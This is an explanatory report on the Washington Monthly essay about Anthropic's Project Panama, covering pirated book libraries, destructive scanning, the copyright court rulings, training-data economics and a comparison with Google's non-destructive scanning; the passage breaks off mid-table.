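# Washington Monthly on Anthropic's Project Panama: old books, destructive scanning and the supply of human writing

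## What Washington Monthly reported in August 2026

Washington Monthly, an American magazine of politics and policy, published Pedro Gonzalez's essay "Burning the Past to Build the Future" on 10 August 2026. The essay is about Project Panama, which was the internal name at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, for a programme it began in 2024 to buy print books in bulk and scan them destructively. In destructive scanning, workers cut off a book's binding so that the loose pages can go through a fast scanner, and then discard the paper. Gonzalez argues that Anthropic is using up old books to get text written by humans, while its own technology makes such text harder to find.

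The magazine words this thesis in two ways. In the summary line above the essay, it names Anthropic and Project Panama. In a nearly identical line on its author page, *Pedro Gonzalez*, it says that "AI companies" in general cut the books apart. The essay moves between the two, with some evidence about Anthropic and some about other firms that booksellers suspect of buying for AI developers.

The article is an argumentative essay, and Gonzalez quotes no interviews of his own. He takes Anthropic's planning document from The Washington Post, which reported on it in January 2026, about a week after it became public in legal filings. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reproduced the opening of that report, in which the Post dated the project's expansion to early 2024 and described executives who wanted to keep it quiet. Gonzalez draws the history of Anthropic's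 book collection from the record of a copyright suit by three authors, particularly Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. His accounts of strange bulk orders in the used-book trade come from the American news site 404 Media and the broadcasters BNR in the Netherlands and SRF in Switzerland.

### The claims

Gonzalez makes seven main claims.

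1. Project Panama is cutting up books now. Large stocks of print books sit in warehouses at undisclosed locations, waiting for workers to scan them into a "central library", Anthropic's permanent store of digital books. Gonzalez cites no source for this present-tense description. He grants that destructive scanning is fairly common and says that Panama differs in its scale.
2. The more books Anthropic destroys, the better its models become at producing text that nobody can tell from human writing.
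3. Anthropic chose destruction because it was the fastest and cheapest course, and put speed ahead of preserving unique and rare texts. Gonzalez points to two roads not taken. Tom Turvey, whom Anthropic hired in 2024 after his work on Google Books, asked publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Google itself had scanned more than 40 million books without destroying them.
4. Anthropic hid the project because it expected a scandal. The planning document includes the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."
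5. Books published before 2022 carry a premium, because they are much less likely to contain AI-written text. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in that year.
6. Middlemen are buying books for AI companies. Gonzalez presents this largely as the suspicion of booksellers, names the book-data firm ISBNdb, the Singapore lab 2077AI and the Canadian company Zoom Books, and reports that ISBNdb and Zoom Books deny it.
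7. A federal court has approved the practice for purchased books. Alsup held that scanning them and training on them was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Gonzalez calls the ruling a significant but partial victory, since Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.

### The wider argument

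The essay's title alludes to book burning, and Gonzalez makes the comparison explicit by citing *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's 1953 novel about a society whose firemen burn books. He writes that Project Panama sounds like Bradbury's fiction, calls it a modern variation on book burning, and later contrasts "Fahrenheit 451-style" destruction with Google's method. He bases the parallel on the physical destruction of the books and on an attitude he sees behind it, that creative work has little value to AI companies beyond its use as material for their products. He does not accuse Anthropic of the firemen's motive, which is to stop anyone from reading the books.

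He infers this attitude from Anthropic's conduct. The company knew of ways to obtain text without destroying the books, but it dropped those methods and kept quiet about the one it chose. In his view, Anthropic would have taken longer or paid more if it respected the books, and would have explained its conduct publicly if it thought it was defensible.

Gonzalez then compares the anger over Project Panama to public dislike of an AI-powered surveillance network, citing Flock, an Atlanta company that sells automated licence-plate readers. He also compares it to protests in Ohio, where he lives, against a proposal to make it easier for data centres to discharge wastewater into lakes and rivers. He argues that the same fear underlies all three: that the people who build and own AI are expanding it very quickly, with little regard for the damage to books, art, privacy or the environment.

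Gonzalez concedes that many books, perhaps most, end up in landfill or recycling without any help from AI companies. He also cites Alex Reisner's point, from an essay in The Atlantic, that the destroyed books include technical and academic works few people would miss. Neither concession changes his view much, because he thinks anyone who dismisses the outcry as a hobby of book lovers has missed its point. His complaint would stand, on its own terms, even if every scanned book survived in other copies. It would be much weaker if Anthropic had no workable alternative, or if its reasons for secrecy were ordinary commercial ones.

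### Language models and training

The claims about better models and about the premium on pre-2022 books both depend on what a language model learns from its training text.

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It processes text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. For any passage, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, so a chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. Claude is a service built on a series of such models, with additional software that filters what users type and what they get back.

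Training makes those probabilities useful. A large model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at more or less random values. Training software runs the model on a passage of text and checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next. If that probability was *p*, the error, or loss, is −ln *p*. Suppose the passage is "The ship sailed into the" and the next word in the book is "harbour". A model that gave "harbour" a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6; one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and moves on to the next piece of text. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned the regularities of its training text, such as spelling, grammar, recurring facts and the way an argument or a scene tends to develop. It may also retain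 some passages more or less word for word, which engineers call memorisation.

This procedure does not separate good text from bad, or human text from machine text. The model learns to produce text like whatever it is trained on, so developers put a lot of effort into choosing the text beforehand. The sources they select for a particular model, and the proportions of each, are called its data mix.

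The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Anthropic turned stored books into training data. Engineers first browsed the central library and its catalogue to learn each book's language and subject and whether its author was famous. They copied the sets they thought best into a working collection, then removed page numbers, headers and footers from the copies. They could also drop duplicates at this stage. To tokenise each cleaned book, Anthropic reduced some words to simpler forms (such as "studying" to "study"), grouped the characters into short sequences and replaced each sequence with a number from a dictionary it had made. Training software then copied these strings of numbers so many times that Anthropic told the court it could not practically estimate the total.

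Buying and scanning a book is therefore separate from training on it. Alsup found that Anthropic used two different subsets of the scanned print books in the data mixes for two different models, and that each subset was only a fraction of the whole. Anthropic planned to keep the rest, and it retained books in the central library even after deciding not to use them for training, or never to do so again.

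### From a printed page to text

A scanner records a page as a grid of light and dark dots. A computer can display this image but cannot search it for a word, and training software cannot divide it into tokens as it would a text file. Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the image to text by finding the lines of print and working out which letter each shape most probably is. Anthropic's scanning contractors delivered each book as a PDF file containing both the page images and this machine-readable text.

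OCR may read "rn" as "m", miss words where the ink has faded or the page curves into the spine, and misread old typefaces. English printers before about 1800 used a long form of the letter *s* that looks much like an *f*, and software built for modern print often confuses the two. OCR makes far fewer errors on modern books in clean type.

### ISBNs

A buyer ordering a million different books needs to specify exactly which ones, and the book trade uses the International Standard Book Number (ISBN) for this. *Every Book a Number* (2018), an explanation from the American standards body NISO, defines an ISBN as a 13-digit number for one publication, in one format, from one publisher. The hardback and the paperback of a novel therefore have different ISBNs, and a later edition from another publisher has a third.

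An ISBN's digits fall into five parts. The first is a three-digit prefix. According to the International ISBN Agency's *What is an ISBN?*, the next three are one to five digits for a country, region or language area, up to seven for the publisher, and up to six for the particular edition and format. The last is a check digit, chosen so that multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives a multiple of ten. This lets a computer catch most typing errors in an order. Publishers, booksellers, libraries and online retailers all use the ISBN to order books.

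The ISBN, then ten digits long, became an international standard in 1970, after an international committee adapted a British numbering scheme (Griffiths, 2011). A book published in 1930 has no ISBN, though a later reissue may have one. A buyer who works from a list of ISBNs is therefore asking for editions from about 1970 onwards. Each ISBN identifies an edition, so a copy with the author's signature or a previous owner's notes in the margin has the same ISBN as every other copy of that edition.

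### Old, out of print and rare

The Washington Monthly essay uses "old", "rare" and "out of print" close together, but a book can easily be one without being the others.

Whether a book counts as old depends on what it is compared with. Library and Archives Canada's *From our rare book vault* (2013) gives the example of two books from 1760, one printed in France and one in Canada. The French book is not especially old, since Europeans had by then been printing for some 300 years. The Canadian one is extremely old for its country, because the first press reached Canada only in 1751. The institution considers anything printed in Canada before 1867 old enough for its rare book collection. The market in text for AI uses a much later cutoff, where a "pre-2022 book" is any print book published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

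A book is out of print when its publisher no longer sells new copies, regardless of how many copies still exist. A cookbook that sold half a million copies in 1985 may have been out of print for decades and still be common in charity shops.

Gonzalez reports Reisner's observation that some of the destroyed books were "rare" only because they were out of print. Reisner was distinguishing out-of-print books from rare ones, of which few copies survive. Shakespeare's plays are still in print, for example, but the 1623 First Folio is rare. A minor technical report from the 1970s, printed in a run of two hundred, can be both out of print and rare, even if no collector has ever looked for it. Elsewhere in the essay, Gonzalez writes that Anthropic failed to preserve unique and rare texts, but names none.

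## 2021 to 2023: pirated books, and what books add to a language model

Anthropic was collecting books three years before Project Panama began, and it paid nothing for the first ones. Former employees of OpenAI founded the company in January 2021. By the end of February, co-founder Ben Mann had downloaded Books3, a pirate library (an online collection of books copied without permission). Over the next year and a half, he and his colleagues took millions more books from two other collections.

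### Three pirate libraries

Books3 held the extracted text of 196,640 books, each paired with a file name, so Anthropic could use it almost at once. Judge Alsup wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) that Mann wanted to avoid the trouble of paying and hoped the books would be useful for training language models or for something else.

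In June 2021 Mann turned to Library Genesis (LibGen). The authorities were closing pirate libraries that ran from a central site, so he took LibGen's books from copies other people held, using the file-sharing system BitTorrent. BitTorrent splits a file into small pieces, which a user's computer collects from other computers and reassembles. He downloaded at least five million copies, still in ebook formats and mostly with their covers.

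BitTorrent also encourages users to pass pieces on to others. The academic publisher Cognella, which sued Anthropic in May 2026, therefore alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that the company distributed pirated books as well as taking them.

The last collection, Pirate Library Mirror, was a copy of Z-Library, a site that third parties had made by copying and improving LibGen. Others copied Z-Library before the FBI shut it down. When Mann saw that the new copy was ready to download, he messaged colleagues "just in time!" and one of them replied "zlibrary my beloved". Engineers had already compared its seven million copies of books with the five million Anthropic held from LibGen. In July 2022 they downloaded only the ones Anthropic lacked, at least two million.

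The commonly cited total of "over seven million" counts copies, and the number of different titles is lower. Anthropic had five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example. Mohit Iyyer, an expert witness for Anthropic, looked for 82 popular titles and found 65, 70 and 78 of them in the three collections. Anthropic assumed about five million different works when it estimated its possible damages.

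The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could have bought books from many places, but preferred to pirate them to avoid what chief executive Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". Washington Monthly takes the phrase to mean negotiating with publishers. Judge Alsup applied it more broadly, to the work of acquiring books lawfully, and buying from a bookseller doesn't require negotiating with a publisher.

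### Second thoughts about pirated books

Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", in words Alsup quoted from an internal message. It kept the files anyway, and its handling of them led to the $1.5 billion settlement.

Washington Monthly describes this change as a response to the risk of training a model "entirely on pirated books". The court record does not show that Anthropic ever did that. Anthropic combined books with websites and other text in its training data, and its engineers used different portions of the pirated collections for different models.

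It is still unclear how much of the pirated text went into models that Anthropic sold. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted by How It Was Destroying*, an article for the technology site Futurism, that the company denied training any of its commercial models on pirated books. Anthropic's denial in its legal filings was narrower and did not cover Books3. It said that it had never trained a revenue-earning model on its LibGen data, or a complete model on Pirate Library Mirror.

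Alsup found that Anthropic had used portions of all three collections to train different models. Both accounts could be true if the models trained on LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror were experiments that the company never finished or never sold. Anthropic gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the contents of various data mixes, which might have settled the question, but took it back in April 2025. This left gaps in the evidence, which Alsup held against the company.

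### Why Anthropic wanted books

The plainest statement of motive is in an internal document from January 2023, quoted by Price. In it, an Anthropic co-founder theorised that books could teach models "how to write well", whereas other training text would lead them to mimic "low quality internet speak".

Alsup found that, as Anthropic trained more models, it became convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. He also found that it came to value most highly books like those by the three authors suing it, because customers wanted Claude to write as accurately and compellingly as those authors did. In one internal document, Anthropic asked for "good writing" of a kind "an editor would approve of". Those words are Anthropic's own, but Alsup's findings need some care because Anthropic had asked for a ruling without a trial, so he had to resolve disputed evidence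 in the authors' favour. The authors wanted to show that Anthropic had chosen their books for their creative expression.

Books differ from most web text in three ways that matter for training.

The first is editing. Models pick up mistakes from their training text, and published books, unlike forum posts, have usually been through an editor who removed repetition, muddled sentences and factual errors.

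Books are also long. If a novelist mentions a locked drawer in chapter two and a character opens it in chapter twenty, a model that can still draw on the earlier passage will give a higher probability to what is in the drawer, and so have a lower loss. Over many books, training rewards the model for keeping track of characters and arguments across long stretches, which a 400-word web page is too short to do. But the model can only connect two passages if the training software feeds it a piece of text long enough to contain both.

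Finally, nonfiction books collect and order facts. A chemistry textbook introduces terms before it uses them and works through problems step by step, while the same information on the web may be scattered over hundreds of contradictory pages. Alsup lists "well-curated facts," "well-organized analyses" and captivating stories among the things Anthropic was looking for.

Different books seem to have helped with different tasks. In *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted two statements from the authors' brief, "fiction books improve prose" and "math/science books improve coding". Anthropic had asked to seal the second, but she refused because both were basic to the arguments in the case. She also refused to seal an employee's statement that books are better than web content. The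 effect on coding may be partly explained by what mathematics books and computer programs have in common. Both use exact notation, and an error in one step usually spoils the steps after it. Neither quoted statement includes a figure for the size of the improvement, and the authors' lawyers selected both.

Cognella makes a similar case for its own textbooks and course readers. It calls published writing the "gold standard" for training because it is typically structured, long and highly polished. Cognella is suing for damages, so it has an interest in saying this. Its more useful evidence is that companies have paid for scholarly text when they could have trained on free web pages. Microsoft paid Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, an initial $10 million to use its content to improve AI systems, and Wiley sold academic content to an unnamed large technology company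 in 2024.

### How much text a million books contain

Measured in tokens, book collections are smaller than they sound. A book of 100,000 words is about the length of a 350-page novel. One million such books contain

1,000,000 × 100,000 = 100 billion words.

English text usually comes to about 1.3 tokens per word, so a million books hold roughly 130 billion tokens.

A large training run now uses far more. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that Thinking Machines Lab trained its model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. A million books would be about 0.3% of that. The table compares the collections Anthropic downloaded with that run and with a much smaller one of one trillion tokens.

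| Collection | Approximate tokens | Share of a 1-trillion-token run | Share of a 45-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 (196,640 books) | 26 billion | 2.6% | 0.06% |
| One million books | 130 billion | 13% | 0.3% |
| LibGen download (5 million copies) | 650 billion | 65% | 1.4% |
| All pirated copies (7 million) | 910 billion | 91% | 2.0% |

These figures are upper limits for the pirated collections, which contain many duplicates. They also assume 100,000 words per book, which is too many for a children's story and too few for a legal treatise.

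In his fair use order, Alsup wrote that both sides agreed training took billions of words. He estimated that a model trained only on books would need millions of them, and that one trained on a mix with a small fraction of books would still need hundreds of thousands. At 100,000 words each, 300,000 books contain 30 billion words, and three million contain 300 billion.

That fits a training run of hundreds of billions of words, but it is too low for the scale Anthropic described. Its lawyers wrote of trillions of words in its models, a figure that Martínez-Olguín declined to keep sealed. A single trillion words would take ten million books of this length, more than all the copies Anthropic had pirated, so most of the text for a model of that size had to come from sources other than books.

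A collection's influence depends on more than its size, however, because engineers can train a model on a good source several times and on a poor one only once, or only in part. If they used a million books three times in a run of ten trillion tokens, the books would supply 390 billion tokens, or 3.9% of the run, though they made up a smaller share of the stored text. In its filings, Anthropic distinguishes the tokens a source contains from the tokens sampled from it, which suggests that it weighted its sources this way.

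Anthropic found early on that when its data mix held several copies of the same book, the model memorised the text and performed worse. After training on its best books a few times, a developer gains more from different books than from repeating the same ones. This gives some support to the idea that Anthropic had a use for a very large library, even if no single model was trained on all of it.

### What happened with more books, or fewer

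Engineers can estimate what a source contributes to a model by running an ablation study. They train two models that are alike except that only one has the source in its training data, then give both the same tests and compare the scores. The comparison is fair only if the engineers replace the missing source with other text, so that both models train for equally long.

Anthropic ran such tests on books. Alsup found that it had studied the effects of using more, fewer and different books, including subsets of both the pirated and the scanned ones. One internal write-up is titled "Ablation Study: Books Data Exploration Scaffolded Results". In January 2026 Martínez-Olguín ordered Anthropic to release parts of its text but let the company keep the graphs sealed. She also sealed a passage by Ben Zhao, the authors' technical expert, which quantified the benefit of books against the extra computing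 needed to get the same result without them. That figure would be the most direct measure of what books were worth to Anthropic.

In explaining why she unsealed other documents, she wrote that the redactions in a study on removing duplicates seemed designed to make readers think that Anthropic's results differed from published ones, and added, "Not so." In another document, a write-up on book data, an employee had commented, "I'm not sure there's anything actionable here." The remark suggests that at least one of Anthropic's investigations of books led to no clear next step.

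Anthropic's own change of policy gave rougher evidence of what books add to a model. When the company stopped training on pirated books, its models suffered what an internal message called a "performance hit". Anthropic wanted to recover by finding books that at least matched the "old-books quality" it had lost, so it identified books to buy. Alsup explained that "old-books" referred to the pirated books Anthropic had been using before, whatever their age.

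The drop in performance is good evidence that those books helped the models. It is hard to say how much, because the court gave neither the size of the drop nor the tests on which it appeared. The lost books may have been better than whatever replaced them, or Anthropic may simply have had a smaller amount of good text overall. The drop also fits poorly with a broad reading of Anthropic's denial, since removing the pirated books could only have hurt models that would otherwise have trained on them.

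#### Does Claude become indistinguishable from a human writer?

Washington Monthly's claim that destroying more books makes Claude's output "indistinguishable from the real thing" goes further than saying that books help.

The claim is well grounded in how training works, because a model that gets better at predicting well-edited human prose can also produce more convincing examples of it. The judge partly supported the claim when he accepted that Claude could help less capable writers produce works as well written as the plaintiffs'.

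Still, readers may easily recognise a well-written text as a machine's work if the machine has habits that human writers lack, and they may mistake a clumsy one for human writing. To test the magazine's claim, someone would need to train several models on different numbers of books, keep everything else the same, and ask readers to tell the models' output from human writing. Alsup describes no such test in his account of the facts. He says Anthropic's experiments were meant to improve Claude's performance for paying customers.

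The record also doesn't show that models improve steadily with every additional book. Anthropic used only selected parts of its library, though it would have had reason to put the whole library into every model if more were always better. Cognella quotes the U.S. Copyright Office as saying that more training data typically improves a model's performance, but that recent research from major developers suggests quality may matter even more than quantity. A book of average length adds 130,000 tokens, about three billionths of a training run the size of Inkling's.

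A chatbot's style also depends on later training. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, including books, and then on a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples for specific tasks. This second stage teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions, and it can also give the chatbot a style unlike that of most novelists. A change in how human Claude sounds could therefore come from either stage, and the number of books used in training is not enough to determine which.

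### Training without books

Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books, or without any books at all. But it would have had to spend more on other things, such as staff writers to produce competing examples of good writing, engineers to turn bad examples into better ones, and energy for more rounds of training and fine-tuning.

The judge again took the authors' evidence as true for the purposes of his ruling. The authors raised the point to argue that Anthropic had no need to copy their work. He thought the argument had some merit but rejected its conclusion, because the legal test is whether copying was reasonably necessary, and copying can meet that test without being strictly necessary. The cost comparison also helps to explain the company's preference. Authors and editors had already done the expensive work of producing good prose, and buying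 a used copy of a book costs much less than commissioning a new book.

In January 2024, OpenAI stated that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" (quoted in Willison, 2024). This is compatible with Alsup's point about books, because OpenAI was talking about copyrighted material of every kind, including blog posts, photographs, forum posts and scraps of software code. A developer could leave out every book and still train on billions of copyrighted web pages.

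Neither shows how good a model trained without books would be. The sealed comparison between books and extra computing suggests that Anthropic could at least estimate this from its own data. Alsup said only that having canonical texts to draw on "helped".

### Good writing, or writing without AI?

Anthropic's documented reasons for using books in these years are that it wanted better prose than the web offered and thought books were the cheapest source of it. When it became uneasy about piracy, it cited legal risk. Alsup's account of the company's reasons, from the first downloads to the decision to buy print books, includes nothing about keeping AI-written text out of the training data.

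The dates also make it unlikely that Anthropic wanted these collections because it feared AI-written books. Mann downloaded Books3 and LibGen in 2021, and Anthropic took its books from Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models could already write passable paragraphs by then, but the web was not yet full of their output.

The January 2023 document is harder to interpret because the co-founder wrote it two months after ChatGPT came out, so "low quality internet speak" could in principle include machine-written text. The co-founder more likely meant the way people write online, since the complaint is about quality and the remedy is to learn to write well. A company worried mainly about AI-written text could also have used older web pages, which would be free of it but still full of internet speak.

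The books Anthropic later bought and scanned included Andrea Bartz's *The Spare Room*, a novel published in 2023, after the date from which the book trade now worries about AI-written text. The company therefore had no strict rule against books published after ChatGPT's release. One novel can't establish a buying policy, though, and Anthropic may have preferred older books in a way the court had no reason to mention.

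## 2024: how Project Panama bought, cut and scanned books

Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's effort to scan library books, joined Anthropic in February 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, his task was to obtain "all the books in the world" while avoiding as much of the "slog" Amodei had complained about as possible. Google had pursued much the same aim for two decades, but it borrowed the books it scanned and returned them afterward.

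The record contains little about who worked with Turvey. Alsup mentions "Turvey and his team" without giving the team's size. Martínez-Olguín noted in her sealing order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic's data team had four people when one internal memo was written, more than two years before the order. Contractors did the cutting and scanning.

Anthropic estimated that there were about 130 million unique books in the world, according to Hershberger (2026), *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book*, in the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch. Google had published almost exactly the same estimate in 2010, so Anthropic may have borrowed it. Anthropic could never have bought a copy of every book, because many old titles survive only in libraries.

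### The licensing inquiry

In spring 2024 Turvey sent what Alsup calls "an email or two" to major publishers, asking about licences to train AI on their books. A licence would have let Anthropic use the text and probably provided clean digital files, making scanning unnecessary. Turvey then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued, since another large technology company soon made a deal with a major publisher. Publishers Weekly suggests that the judge may have had HarperCollins or Wiley in mind, both of which licensed books in 2024.

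Alsup's account suggests that Anthropic tried licensing first and then bought print books instead, but the dates allow another reading. The Washington Post reported that Project Panama expanded in early 2024, so Anthropic may already have been planning to buy and scan books when Turvey wrote to the publishers. If so, his emails were a side inquiry, and he had less reason to follow them up.

Anthropic (2025) later argued in its motion for summary judgment that no market for training licences could develop, because a training corpus contains trillions of data points from billions of works. That argument is good for the web, where almost every page has a different owner, but much weaker for books, since one contract with a large publisher can cover thousands of titles. Anthropic maintained that licensing was impracticable even for its book collections alone.

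Price is a better argument for the company. Publishers Weekly reported that under the HarperCollins deal, the author and publisher split a fee of $5,000 per book. At that rate, a million books would cost $5 billion. A budget of $50 million would license 10,000 books. At 100,000 words each, they would provide about 1.3 billion tokens, which is very little for a large training run. Anthropic might have negotiated a bulk discount, but it would have had to be enormous to bring the price near that of a used paperback.

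A used paperback did not come with permission to train on its text, which is what HarperCollins was selling. In 2024 no court had yet decided whether a company could scan a purchased book and train a model on it. By buying used copies, Anthropic paid far less per book but took on a legal risk that a licence would have removed.

### Buying millions of books

Turvey and his team emailed major book distributors and retailers about buying print copies in bulk for a "research library". Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of books, often secondhand.

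Euronews' *Project Panama* (2026) names two of the sellers. Better World Books is an American company that sells second-hand books online, including many that libraries have discarded, and World of Books is a large British dealer in used books. Court exhibits also point to Better World Books. One is a list titled "BWB Remaining Currently Available Consumer Inventory", in which BWB apparently stands for the company's name. The word "remaining" suggests that Anthropic had already bought, or at least considered, part of the company's stock.

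Reports conflict over whether Anthropic bought books from the Strand, an independent bookshop in New York. Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know* lists it among the places where Anthropic "spent a bundle", along with libraries and online second-hand shops. But the article summarises The Washington Post's reporting and cites no invoice or contract. Alsup does not name the Strand in his account of the purchases, nor does Martínez-Olguín in her list of exhibits. Without a record of a sale, the Strand's involvement is unconfirmed. The claim about libraries is also unconfirmed, since Anthropic could have bought former library books from a dealer such as Better World Books.

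Other exhibits give some idea of what Anthropic was looking for. Minutes of a content acquisition meeting list consumer non-fiction, textbooks and religion among the subjects and formats. One email is to Oceano, a Mexican bookseller, so the team was probably interested in Spanish-language books too. Another discusses the cost of buying every book in LibGen, one of the pirate libraries Anthropic had already downloaded.

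Anthropic paid for some books it had already pirated. The three authors who sued had written nine of the books at issue, and Alsup found that Anthropic had scanned print copies of all nine. Six were also in the pirated collections. The other three, including Bartz's *The Spare Room*, appear only on Alsup's list of scanned books.

In meetings with finance staff, Anthropic's data team discussed treating the books as a capital asset, which is something a company owns and expects to use for years. Martínez-Olguín said this meant Anthropic would keep the books forever and account for them accordingly. Since the contractors threw the paper away, the lasting asset was presumably the digital copy.

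### Cutting and scanning

Once a book reached a contractor, turning it into a file took several steps.

1. A worker cut off the binding. Landymore quotes a document that describes a "hydraulic powered cutting machine" for this job. Such a machine clamps the book and drives a long blade down through all the pages just inside the spine, removing the glue or stitching that held them together.
2. Workers trimmed the loose pages to a size the scanner could handle. Stray glue makes sheets stick together, and a feeder works best when every sheet in a stack has the same dimensions.
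3. A scanner drew the sheets through one by one. The documents specify "high speed, high quality, production level scanners". Machines of this class usually photograph both sides of a sheet in one pass.
4. Software recognised the text on each page, and the contractor delivered the book as a searchable PDF. For softcover books, the file also included the front and back covers. Alsup does not mention cover scans for hardbacks, whose stiff boards would not go through a sheet feeder.
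5. Anthropic added the book to its own catalogue, so that staff could later find it by its bibliographic details.
6. A recycling company collected the paper.

Cutting makes scanning easier because each page lies flat, without the curve near the spine that causes recognition errors. But two loose sheets may go through the scanner together, which loses two pages of text, and a careless cut can remove letters printed close to the spine. If nobody notices until the pages have been recycled, the only remedy is to buy another copy.

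The request that Anthropic sent to scanning companies called for a contractor able to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months, according to Literary Hub. Six months contain about 130 working days, which gives

500,000 ÷ 130 ≈ 3,800 books a day, and
2,000,000 ÷ 130 ≈ 15,400 books a day.

That is 8 to 32 books a minute over an eight-hour shift. Working seven days a week would lower the daily figures to about 2,700 and 11,000.

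A 350-page novel has 175 sheets, which a production scanner running at a typical 150 sheets a minute can scan in 70 seconds. If the scanner runs for only half the shift because workers have to load paper and clear jams, it scans about 205 books a day. The contractor would then need 19 scanners to meet the lower target and 75 to meet the higher one. Both are feasible for a large scanning business, and a second shift would halve the number of scanners needed.

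Anthropic asked for these terms, but the actual output may have been different. Turvey wrote to publishers in spring 2024, and Alsup described millions of scanned books in June 2025, at most about 15 months later. At the requested rates, one contractor would have scanned between 1.25 million and five million books in that time. Alsup's "millions" therefore fits those rates fairly well, especially as he refers to more than one scanning company.

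Even at the higher rate of four million books a year, Anthropic would need more than 32 years to reach its stated goal of scanning 130 million.

### What the public record gives for spending and totals

Literary Hub puts the spending at "tens of millions of dollars". If that means less than $100 million, and "millions" of books means at least two million, Anthropic paid less than $50 a book on average. The average could be far lower, for example $5 if it bought four million books for $20 million. It is unclear whether the spending figure includes scanning.

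Better figures exist, but most are still secret. In January 2026 Martínez-Olguín reviewed the redactions one by one and generally made the scale of the project public while letting Anthropic hide the exact numbers and prices.

| Subject | Open to the public | Sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Books and spending, in Anthropic's main brief | Units written as words, such as "million" | The digits |
| Books bought compared with books used, in the authors' brief | Everything after the first digit | The first digit of each number |
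| A scanning proposal that names Datamation, apparently a scanning company | Quantities | Prices |
| Books to buy or license from particular sources | None of the figures | Volumes and prices |
| What Anthropic was willing to pay for a book | Rough figures | Detailed calculations |
| Possible future investment in books | None of the figures | The range |

The Datamation proposal's title does not show that the company won the work. The last row of the table is relevant to Washington Monthly's claim that Project Panama is cutting up books now. Martínez-Olguín kept that range secret partly because it concerned future spending, so someone involved in the case expected, or at least considered, further purchases. There is also an internal document titled "Data Acquisition Opportunity 2025".

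That does not establish that the project was active in August 2026. Washington Monthly describes warehouses of books waiting to be scanned, and the court documents include a photograph of one, but the photograph shows stock from some earlier date. The company may have continued, paused or finished the work since then.

### From the central library to a model

Anthropic put every scanned book into its central library but used only some of them to train its models. Fortune (2026) and Literary Hub are too broad in saying that Anthropic used the scanned books for training.

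Once a book arrived as a PDF, engineers had to find it among millions of files, so Anthropic kept working on its search tools. One internal review looked at what researchers had to do to search for a book, and proposed better catalogue data and fewer separate systems.

If an engineer includes the novel in a training set, software copies the text and cleans the copy, leaving the original PDF in the library. Cleaning removes repeated page headers. If the novel's title is printed at the top of every second page, the raw text contains it about 175 times, usually in the middle of a sentence, and a model trained on that text would learn to insert titles in the middle of its own sentences.

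Removing duplicates was useful because Anthropic's scanned and pirated collections overlapped, and the same novel might otherwise have entered the training data several times. Software then turns the text into tokens. Anthropic told the court that it also randomises certain sequences, largely to stop the model from memorising passages.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers representing how the token relates to others. "Bank" needs different numbers in a sentence about money than in one about a river, and the model learns to use the surrounding words to tell the two meanings apart. Anthropic estimates that the whole training process takes around a million billion billion calculations.

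The two sides disagreed about what remains of a novel after training. Anthropic said that the model holds only numerical values and no longer uses the corpus. The authors argued that the model keeps a compressed copy of the works it trained on and could reproduce them almost word for word. Alsup accepted the authors' version for the purposes of his ruling. He also found that Claude had additional software to keep such text from reaching users.

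Engineers revised their selections over time, so the novel might be in one model's data mix and missing from the next. Alsup described two subsets of the scanned books, but in a footnote he cites the authors' expert as saying there were at least three.

It is hard to say how small the fraction was, because the first digits of the numbers of books bought and used are sealed. But Martínez-Olguín refused to seal the share of training tokens that came from scanned books, reasoning that readers needed it to assess the dispute.

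The novel stays in the library even if no engineer ever picks it, because Anthropic saw "no compelling reason to delete a book". Huxiu's *重生之我在Anthropic 做耗材* (2026), a Chinese article told from the point of view of a second-hand book, describes most of the scanned books as not yet picked and archived for an uncertain future use. Anthropic destroyed the paper copies of those books and has so far gained no training benefit from them.

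### Scanning without destroying the book

Washington Monthly's main evidence that Anthropic had a choice is Google Books. Google began scanning university library collections in 2004, and the printed books went back to the shelves. Anthropic (2025) said in a supplementary brief that Google kept one digital copy and gave others to HathiTrust, a digital library that thirteen universities announced in 2008.

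Google photographed its books with overhead cameras. In a 2017 history of the project for The Atlantic, James Somers described an operator turning the pages by hand while the book lay in a motorised cradle that supported its spine. Whenever the operator pressed a foot pedal, the cameras photographed the two facing pages. Google measured the curve of the paper with projected light, and software used these measurements to flatten the page image and straighten the lines of text before text recognition. The results were good enough for searching, though some Google scans have blurred pages or show an operator's fingers.

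Somers gives a speed of up to 1,000 pages an hour. The table compares that with the sheet-fed scanner's speed, for a 350-page book and an eight-hour shift.

| | Loose sheets in a feeder | Cameras over an open book |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time per book | 70 seconds | 21 minutes |
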